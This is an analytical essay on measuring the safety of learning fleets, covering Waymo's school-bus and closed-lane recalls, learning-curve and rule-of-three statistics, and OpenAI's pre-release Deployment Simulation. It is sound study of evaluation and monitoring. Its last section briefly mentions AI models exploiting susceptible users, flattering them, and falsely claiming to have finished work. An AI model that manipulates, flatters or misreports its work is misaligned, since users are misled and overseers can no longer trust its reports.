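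The reports cannot measure how often anything goes wrong, because they are voluntary and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. AOPA says that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, so mistakes that could bring a penalty are probably over-represented. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. If reports of one hazard doubled, the hazard might have become more common, or pilots might have become more willing to report it.

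NASA's system is a precedent for having an independent body hold the records, but not for keeping failures out of training, because NASA publishes its findings so that everybody can learn from them. A custodian for robotaxis would have to work differently. It could draw a random sample from an operator's complete log, keep those cases secret and tell the operator only how well each new software version handled them. The log would also supply the exposure figures that NASA lacks. But the operator would still decide what its cars record.

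### The cost of holding failures back

Critics object that this approach leaves people exposed to dangers the operator already knows about. If the operator kept a near miss in a sealed test set and another of its cars then hit somebody in the same way, it could hardly justify that decision to the victim by saying it needed the case for its statistics.

The risk of withholding failures from training depends on how often each fault repeats. Suppose an operator holds out a random 20% of its failures. A fault that appears only once has a 20% chance of being left out of training. For a fault that appears twice, at unrelated places, the chance is 4%, and for three appearances it is 0.8%. The danger therefore comes mainly from rare faults. An operator could exempt the gravest cases and train on all of them, but its held-out score would then not cover those cases. Choosing the held-out cases by hand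 would be worse, because engineers could inflate the score by withholding the easy ones.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues that training on a measure can be the better choice even when it ruins the measure. In the example with 1,000 systems, saving the test for the end gave developers a 50% chance of an aligned system. If training on the test had raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60%, they would have done better to train on it, even if every system then passed. This is a fair objection to a rule against ever training on a safety test, but developers would need another measure, kept out of training, to learn that the share had reached 60%.

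The reply recommends using good tests on trial runs to find out which training methods work. A fleet operator could do much the same. With 100 known failures, engineers would train on 80, use the other 20 to check whether their repair method carries over to new cases, and then use that method to train the release version on all 100. The operator would have no held-out score for that version, so it would have to measure it with fresh events.

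Fresh events work well for measuring common failures. If a fleet drives three million miles without a particular kind of near miss, the operator can be 95% confident that the near miss happens less than once in a million miles. Waymo's cars cover that distance in under a week, but a fleet that drove 40,000 miles a week would need about a year and a half. Serious injuries are much harder to measure this way. To show that they happen less than once in 100 million miles, even Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without one. That would take about a year and a half, and its software would change many times in that period. Testing this way also exposes people to the new version before anyone knows how well the repair works.

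Sources outside the operator's control can supply some of the missing evidence. Police reports and insurance claims record crashes, and cameras on school buses record cars that pass illegally, whether or not the car's own software registered a mistake. These sources cover only some places and some kinds of failure, but the operator can train on its entire log without compromising this evidence. If it also trains on the bus footage, the cameras will still record new cases.

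## Whether repairs hold: school buses and closed freeways

Supporters of fleet learning say that a fleet needs to fail only once. Waymo's problems with school buses and closed freeway lanes are both good tests of this claim. The school bus case is a good test because cameras on the buses recorded what happened after the repair and a federal regulator monitored it.

### An update that introduced a fault

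On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children and past the bus's stop arm, a sign that swings out to stop traffic. A local television station aired a video of the incident (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an inquiry on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already (NHTSA, 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*).

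In a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid blocking certain priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

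Earlier software had the same rule about blocking buses but did not behave this way. The case shows that a change to one part of the software can disrupt another part that nobody changed. It does not prove that fleet learning caused the fault, because Waymo has not linked the new prediction method to fleet records. Engineers might have caught the problem before release by replaying school-bus stops that the older version had handled well.

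### The repair and the violations that followed

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then kept going. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A company safety committee decided on 30 October to issue the fix before the next regular release, and Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software keeps a car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if the car seems to be blocking someone.

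The repair therefore took eight weeks from the first known failure. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time, and Waymo received 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November. Even with a perfect repair, the whole fleet could repeat the mistake until engineers had found the cause and updated every car.

By then, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came in November, after Waymo had said that its updates would solve the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, sent Waymo a letter, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asking whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided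 on 2 December to file one. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so none had to go to a garage.

Those five violations are weak evidence against the repair, since some of the cars may not yet have received the update. Later violations are harder to dismiss. By late January the district had counted 23, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

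On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) says NHTSA has kept the total confidential. If the total includes all 12 events that led to citations, at least 13 incidents must have come after the update. Austin's published counts can account for at most nine of those.

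A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. The agency also wants to know what caused the later incidents, and the November update was not designed to fix the cause of one of them.

### A wrong answer on 12 January

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" One more car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed it. Nobody crashed. These details come from the National Transportation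 Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The November update dealt with cars that started moving again because they seemed to be in the way. This car stopped and waited for advice, and the advice was wrong. The update may therefore have fixed the fault that engineers found in October without removing the danger to children, since a car could still pass a bus for another reason. An operator that checks only whether each known fault is fixed could count the update as a success while its cars kept passing buses.

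The event would also make a dangerous training example. Nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that Waymo trains on its assistants' answers, but an operator could easily be tempted to, because the answers are ready-made labels for the scenes that its software found hardest. Suppose the software gave a probability of 0.6 that the bus's signals were active, and that it asks for help whenever this probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Training would compare the probability p with a label y, which is 1 if the signals were active and 0 if they were not. For a yes-or-no label like this, the logarithmic loss is:

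loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The correct label is 1, which gives a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and training would raise the probability for scenes like this one. If the operator took the assistant's "No" as the correct label, the loss would be −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and training would lower the probability. The wrong label would also have a stronger effect, because the gradient with respect to the software's log-odds is proportional to the gap between p and y, which is 0.6 for the wrong label and 0.4 for the correct one.

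After enough examples like this, the probability for a bus with strobing lights could fall below 0.1, and the car would then pass the bus without requesting help. The operator would see fewer requests, which could look like progress, but would no longer have a record of the software's uncertainty.

Other parts of the log would support the wrong label. The car and the five other vehicles all passed the bus without a collision. Waymo's researchers have shown that a driving model can learn from the traffic around the car, and most of the traffic in this log broke the law. A rule like the one in RECAP would make the problem worse, because it treats every human correction as good behaviour. The operator could instead have a second person watch the whole clip before an answer goes into training, and could also compare the answer with evidence from outside the car.

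### Cameras on the buses

In Austin, stop-arm cameras on the buses supplied that evidence. On 12 January, a camera showed a Waymo car passing children who were boarding a bus. An automatic review of Waymo's log might have found nothing wrong, because the car had stopped, asked for advice and followed it.

Waymo's monitoring can also catch violations, as it did in the first known case, which led to no citation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how Waymo had learned of each incident. The answers would show how many violations Waymo learned of only from outsiders.

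An analyst with two separate sources can estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose Waymo's monitoring finds 20 violations in a city, the bus cameras find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitoring has caught 10 of the 15 violations the cameras found, or two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all violations, the 20 it found imply a total of 30. The two lists together contain 25, so both sources missed about five. The estimate assumes that the two sources miss violations independently. It would be too low if both tended to miss the same ones, for instance in the dark.

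The cameras cover only the buses that carry them, and a list of violators does not include the Waymo cars that stopped correctly. A school district can therefore count the violations its cameras record but cannot calculate how often Waymo's cars stop correctly.

### Closed freeways

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction.

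The company stopped freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. As with the school buses, part of the problem was that the software prioritised one reasonable aim over a more important one.

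These failures came in groups, and shared software is a likely reason. If seven people drive up to a confusing set of cones, only one may go the wrong way, but seven copies of one program are likely to misread the cones in the same way. If engineers need weeks to prepare a repair, it will come too late for the cars right behind the first one. An operator can act faster by directing its other cars away from the closure, provided somebody notices the first failure in time.

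Waymo's June repair used both approaches. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance. That assistance depends on the assistants giving correct advice. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, eleven weeks after the first incident in Phoenix.

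The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a later recall filing that lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. This was apparently the incident on Highway 101 near Burlingame that led California to act. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

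California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the driverless service there an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

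On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes and has no final software repair, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been obeying an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

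The freeway case is clearer evidence of an incomplete repair than the school-bus case, because cars entered closed lanes again after the whole driverless fleet had the June software. The June repair may still have fixed some kinds of closure. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the autumn incidents also involved the sixth. Investigators would need to compare each closure, and the software in each car, with the cases engineers had used for the repair.

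Keeping driverless cars off freeways prevents all incursions there while the restriction lasts, because it cuts their exposure to zero. It also stops the fleet from gathering driverless experience on freeways. Waymo plans to continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

### How many cars, and how many failures

News reports of these events give a confusing range of vehicle numbers. Most of the differences disappear once the actions are separated.

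| Date | Action | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | School-bus inquiry | 2,000 | NHTSA's early estimate of the fifth-generation fleet |
| 10 December 2025 | School-bus recall | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless cars that had the faulty software |
| June 2026 | Construction-zone recall | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
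| 6 November 2026 | School-bus recall query | 2,895 | Cars in NHTSA's review of the December recall |
| 19 November 2026 | Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls | 4,488 in each | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars |

The query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall it examines, perhaps because Waymo has since retired some of them. The two November recalls appear to cover the same cars, so adding their totals would count the fleet twice. None of these figures measures how many dangerous events occurred. In both the school-bus and construction-zone recalls, Waymo reported the defect in 100% of the cars because they shared the faulty system, though only a small fraction can have passed a bus or entered a closed lane.

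Waymo emphasises that neither the school-bus fault nor the closed-lane incidents caused any collisions. That counts in its favour, but it also means the company's low crash rate cannot show whether these repairs worked. Waymo calls its recalls voluntary and describes the latest two as standard steps in refining its technology. It filed them without an order from NHTSA, although the agency had asked about a school-bus recall before Waymo filed one. The company also says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has had no citations for passing them since March.

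NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the update does not contradict Waymo's claim of improvement, because the period after the update was much longer. For example, if 15 of 40 incidents happened before Waymo finished the update, over eight weeks and about 16 million miles, the rate was 0.94 per million miles. The period from the update to the recall query was almost a year, with perhaps 38 weeks of school. At an average of three million miles a week, the cars would have driven 114 million miles in those weeks, and the other 25 incidents would be 0.22 per million miles, a drop of about three quarters. On these mileage figures, the rate would show no improvement only if at least 88% or so of the incidents came after the update.

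But Waymo's claim about March makes the November update look less effective. If the citations stopped because the incidents did, nearly all of the 25 must have happened between mid-November and March. That period had about 12 weeks of school, or 30 million miles at 2.5 million a week, so the rate would be 0.83 incidents per million miles. That rate is only slightly better than before the update, so most of the improvement would have come from later changes. Police do not cite every violation, so the incidents may have continued after the citations stopped.

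Miles are a poor measure of exposure here, because a car driving at midnight will not meet a school bus. The right denominator is the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus with its signals on, counted separately for the software versions before and after the update. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public. Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, and checking that would require the same count for human drivers. To judge the assistants, an analyst would need to know how many questions about school buses they answered and how many they got wrong.

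The failure rate of the freeway repairs can't be calculated without the number of closed lanes the cars approached, which is missing. Eleven incursions between 1 October and 9 November would be a failure rate of 11% if the cars had approached 100 closures, and about 0.1% if they had approached 10,000.

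## When exposure grows faster than the failure rate falls

Suppose Waymo's school-bus update cut violations per mile by three quarters. If the fleet then drives five times as far, it will commit 25% more violations than before the update. The model below shows how fast the failure rate must fall to offset growth in miles driven. It is an illustration, though Waymo's published figures can supply some of its terms.

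### The condition for rising harm

Expected harm in a week is

H = E × λ × S,

where E is exposure, λ is the failure rate and S is the average severity of a failure. For small changes, the growth rates simply add up. If exposure grows by 5% a month and severity by 1%, perhaps because the cars have moved onto faster roads, harm rises unless the failure rate falls by about 6% a month.

How fast the failure rate falls depends on how quickly the operator learns. A common way to describe this is a learning curve,

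λ = aN⁻ᵇ,

where N is all the exposure so far, a sets the starting level and b measures the speed of learning. If b is zero, the operator learns nothing. If b is 0.5, each doubling of experience cuts the failure rate by 29%.

If weekly exposure E grows exponentially, total exposure eventually grows in proportion to it, so the failure rate is proportional to E⁻ᵇ and the number of failures per week to E¹⁻ᵇ. If severity stays the same, weekly harm rises whenever b is below 1. With b = 0.5 and a tenfold increase in weekly exposure, the failure rate falls to 32% of what it was, but weekly failures rise to 3.2 times their previous number.

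If the same fleet stops growing, weekly exposure stays constant while experience keeps accumulating, so weekly harm falls for any b above zero. With the same b throughout, an operator can cause more harm each week while its fleet expands, then less each week once it stops growing.

A falling failure trend does not mean that every update is an improvement, and a smooth curve fitted to that trend will not reveal a bad update until failures start to arrive. Waymo's August 2025 release, which introduced the school-bus fault, was such an update. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fits related curves to 51 months of takeovers in Waymo's road tests. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), recommends such curves for planning tests but not for judging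 safety.

### What Waymo's figures suggest about learning

Waymo's driverless mileage has more than doubled in nine months. The September 2025 total comes from Shahan's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, and the later totals come from Waymo.

| To the end of | Total driverless miles | Added that quarter in the same four cities |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 million | – |
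| December 2025 | 170.7 million | about 44 million |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | about 44 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | about 48 million |

The last two totals include Atlanta, which Waymo had previously left out. The right-hand column excludes Atlanta and shows much slower growth than the totals, which would eventually double even if the fleet drove the same distance every week. Quarterly mileage in these four cities rose by only about a tenth over the period. The whole fleet's mileage probably grew faster, since the count omits newer cities.

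These figures also allow a rough estimate of b. Multiplying each city's rate of injury crashes by its mileage gives 122 crashes in the four cities by December, from the figures Waymo published at the time, and 176 by June. The cars therefore had 54 injury crashes in the latest 92 million miles, or 0.59 per million, compared with 0.71 per million before. On a learning curve, total crashes grow in proportion to N¹⁻ᵇ, so

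1 − b = ln(176/122) / ln(262.7/170.7) = 0.85,

which makes b about 0.15. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves anything from about −0.1 to 0.4 plausible, but even 0.4 is far below 1.

Part of that small improvement may reflect where the cars drove rather than learning. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about 3.3 injury crashes per million miles where Waymo drove in the later period, down from 3.9 in the earlier one. The fall is steepest in San Francisco, where Waymo was extending its service across the Bay Area, so the cars had probably moved onto easier streets. In both periods, Waymo's cars had about 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had, so after adjusting for the streets, there is almost no sign of learning over the half-year.

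This estimate probably understates how much Waymo's driving has improved. Of the 183 injury crashes in all five cities, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. Other drivers probably caused many of these by hitting a Waymo car from behind, which better software cannot easily prevent.

Minor collisions have recently fallen much faster. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from the state's utilities regulator, which counts any contact, however slight. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% while its collisions fell from 291 to 201, a 41% drop in the rate per mile. A larger share of the miles were driven without passengers, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29%. However, one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car also stayed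 at 4.9 per thousand miles, so their number grew as fast as the mileage.

### The human driving that a fleet replaces

The model so far counts only the harm that the fleet does. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous driver, total harm can fall while the fleet's own crashes increase. Let h be the harm per mile of human driving, and r the number of human miles that each robotaxi mile replaces. The net change in harm is then

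E × (λS − rh).

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, its cars would have about 2.7 injury crashes in a week of four million miles, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. If the fleet drove five times as far at the same crash rate, it would have about 13 a week, compared with about 75 for human drivers. The fleet would have five times as many injury crashes each week, but it would prevent about 62 instead of 12.

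This assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a human one. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, so if only the occupied miles replace human driving, r is 0.52. Injury crashes still fall overall, because r is above the break-even value of 0.67/3.77, or 0.18. The benefit would disappear if only about a third of riders would otherwise have travelled by car, with the rest taking a train, walking or staying at home. A rider who would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi replaces more human-driven miles, since that taxi would have driven some empty miles too.

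Waymo states that total driving would have to increase by over 80% before crashes rose, but this doesn't follow from its figures. Its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced before crashes rose, so on that measure Waymo understates its own case. But if its cars replaced no human driving, every mile would add some risk.

A hazard with no human counterpart has no such offset. Human drivers do not share software, so an update cannot cause them all to make the same mistake the next morning. For that hazard h is zero, and the harm grows with exposure. The lives saved from ordinary crashes may still outweigh this harm, but an analyst has to estimate both to find out. For language models, even h is often unclear. A coding agent's errors can be compared with a programmer's, but someone who talks to a chatbot late at night might otherwise have asked a friend for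 advice or asked no one.

### How many miles count as proof

Rare failures are hard to rule out. If the chance of a failure is p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

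Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied the exact formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a driverless car is no worse would take

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To show that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take about 11 billion miles. The equivalent test for injuries needs only 161 million, because injuries are so much more common.

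Kalra and Paddock also calculated that their hundred cars would need 400 years to measure the death rate to within 20%. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called this figure "just silly" on a mailing list about system safety, because a larger fleet would cover the distance far sooner. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerns whether to allow mass operation, not whether a large fleet has proved safe. A fleet that drives four million miles a week covers 275 million in 16 months, and one that drives 20 million a week does so in 14 weeks. But both fleets expose people to the same number of miles before there is proof. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, about three people would be expected to die in those miles.

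Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to 275 million, but it does not prove that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and the American figure includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo's cars also drove those miles on many successive software versions.

### What carries over after an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a claim about reliability only if it used the same version of the software. By that rule, none of the 271 million miles would support a claim about the next release. This seems too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. But pooling the miles from every version, as Waymo does, assumes that no update makes much difference.

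Zhao, Salako and colleagues work out a position in between. In their method, an assessor states a few defensible beliefs, and the calculation gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The car must then drive 69 million miles without a death for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company then releases an update, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse.

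The most pessimistic case has three possibilities: both versions are a hundred times safer than people (89%), both only just miss the required standard (10%), or the old version was nearly perfect and the new one just misses the standard (1%). Miles without a death from either version are evidence against the second possibility. Only the new version's miles are evidence against the third, because a nearly perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. After 19 million more miles without a death, the weights of the three possibilities fall to about 0.88, 0.04 and 0.01. The first then makes up 95% of the total, so the assessor can approve the claim.

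If the assessor has a 20% doubt about the update, the new version needs about 170 million miles, well over twice what the old one needed. The assessor had strong reasons to trust the old design, but trusts the new one only because it resembles the old one. Extra miles on the old version eventually make this worse, because they make it more believable that the old version was nearly perfect, and so that its record is no evidence about its successor.

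At four million miles a week, a 1% doubt about whether the old record still applies requires about five weeks of driving, and a 20% doubt requires about ten months. The quality of testing before release therefore determines how much of the old record an operator can reuse. An operator whose tests missed a change in how its cars treat school buses would struggle to justify a doubt as small as 1%.

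### Harm before a repair

A fault does damage until someone notices and fixes it. The number of failures before correction is

use per day × failure rate × days to detect and repair.

Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses and takes 30 days to find and fix. A fleet of a few thousand robotaxis that makes 100,000 trips a day would fail about three times before the fix. A language model that people use a billion times a day would fail about 30,000 times. These numbers are invented, but for a given failure rate and repair time, the number of failures is proportional to use.

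Heavy use also brings a fault to light sooner, so equal delays are not realistic. Suppose that people report one failure in 20, and that engineers recognise a pattern after five reports. Each system will then fail about 100 times before anyone notices, which takes almost three years for the robotaxis and less than two and a half hours for the model. If the repair then takes a week, the robotaxis have about an even chance of no further failures in that time, while the model will fail another 7,000 times. Nearly all of the model's failures therefore happen during the repair, whereas most of the robotaxis' failures happen before detection. An operator that could retrain and release in five hours, as Cursor does, would reduce those 7,000 failures to about 200.

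This may be too favorable to the model. Five reports are easy to miss among the complaints from a billion daily uses, and users do not report failures they enjoy, such as flattery.

Waymo received 12 citations over the school-bus fault in the eight weeks between the first known failure and the end of the update. Its mileage totals imply that the cars were driving about 3.3 million miles a week at the time, more than NHTSA's figure of two million. At 20 million miles a week, the same delay would have produced about 70 citations. A growing operator therefore has to detect and repair faults faster to keep the damage from each one constant.

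### Where net harm is most likely

Waymo plans to grow much faster than it has recently. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company intends to expand from 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If weekly mileage rises in proportion, from four million to 20 million, the fleet's total experience would grow about 3.3 times, from roughly 335 million miles to 1.1 billion. With b = 0.5, weekly incidents would rise about 2.8 times. Even with b = 1, they would rise by half, because weekly driving would grow faster than total experience. They would stay constant only if b were about 1.35, and the estimate from Waymo's injury crashes is 0.15. This is good evidence that the fleet's own crashes will increase, but not that total harm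 will, as long as the cars keep replacing more dangerous drivers.

An operator can also make fleet growth depend on evidence of safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on staged deployment, in which a fleet stays small until its record supports a prediction that it will operate safely over the next stage.

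When a fleet expands into new conditions, its existing record becomes weaker evidence just as its exposure grows. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much of a record still counts after such a change. If a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter scenarios add progressively less. Even less of the record should carry over from Phoenix to a city with snow, since nobody could be 90% sure that the new conditions were no worse. So far, Waymo's expansion has not visibly hurt its record. In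 Atlanta, which it added most recently, its cars had seven injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 55.

Crashes on ordinary streets show no sign of becoming more severe. Waymo's figures imply a total of three crashes with serious injuries by December 2025 and the same total by June 2026, after about 100 million more miles. By the rule of three, the rate over that half-year was below about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, although Waymo may still be waiting for some police reports. Waymo's comparison does not cover freeways, where crashes could be more severe because a car at 65 miles per hour carries nearly five times as much energy as one at 30.

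Poor records can also hide a change in severity. Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. A log might show four failures in 50,000 decisions without recording which kind each was. They find that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

Correlated failures, in which many copies go wrong together, don't change the expected number of incidents at a given failure rate, but they make that rate much harder to establish. The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose failures always come in groups of seven, like the seven Waymo cars that entered one closed lane in May. A clean record over n trials then limits the rate of groups to 3/n and the rate of failures to 21/n. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles would rise to 1.9 billion.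 The closed-lane incidents are direct evidence that robotaxi failures cluster, but they are too few to show how much. Zhao, Salako and colleagues leave correlation between failures to future work.

There is little evidence on how long operators take to notice faults that nobody complains about, because such faults are by nature missing from the public record. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known school-bus failure on the day it happened, and users complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o immediately, so neither case shows how slow detection can be.

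Irreversible harm undermines the learning curve, because safety improves only after failures occur. A death on the road cannot be undone, but the harm is limited to the people in one crash, and developers can learn from it before the next. If a single failure could do enormous and permanent damage, the expected number of failures over the whole deployment would have to be far below one. A clean record cannot establish that in advance, because after n uses without a failure, the rule of three still allows up to three expected failures in the next n. Robotaxi data offer no evidence about harm of this kind, because no crash has come close to causing it.

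## What monitoring of frontier models can and cannot show

A car crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and an insurance claim, but when a language model makes up a fact, the only trace may be one sentence in a private conversation, and the user may have believed it. The developer has the conversation, but to calculate a failure rate across millions of conversations, it must decide what counts as a failure and then find the cases. OpenAI now tries to estimate such rates before it releases a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

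### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation. Two of the researchers had earlier trained the therapy chatbot that exploited susceptible users.

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It takes a sample of real conversations with GPT-5.2 and removes identifying details. In each conversation, it picks a user's message at random, deletes everything after it, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for particular kinds of failure. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain invented search results, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once people are using GPT-5.4, the same grader checks real replies, and OpenAI compares the observed rate with the forecast.

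This resembles replaying the Munich left turn on new software, except that OpenAI replays a random sample of ordinary use, not just failures. It can therefore estimate how often a new model will give bad replies before any user receives them. The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not show how a conversation might go wrong over an hour. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

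The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

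### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI registered its forecasts for its reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the later forecasts, which nobody could have fitted to the outcomes, but which OpenAI did not have when it decided to release the model. The original forecasts did not clearly beat either of the simpler methods the team used for comparison.

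One of those methods was OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed. When the rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The cases came from three releases and covered only forbidden content. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed any of the prompts, so the test could not detect a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

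The simulation did less well against the other method, which assumed that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is somewhat reassuring because large changes matter most, but a developer does not know beforehand which categories will have them.

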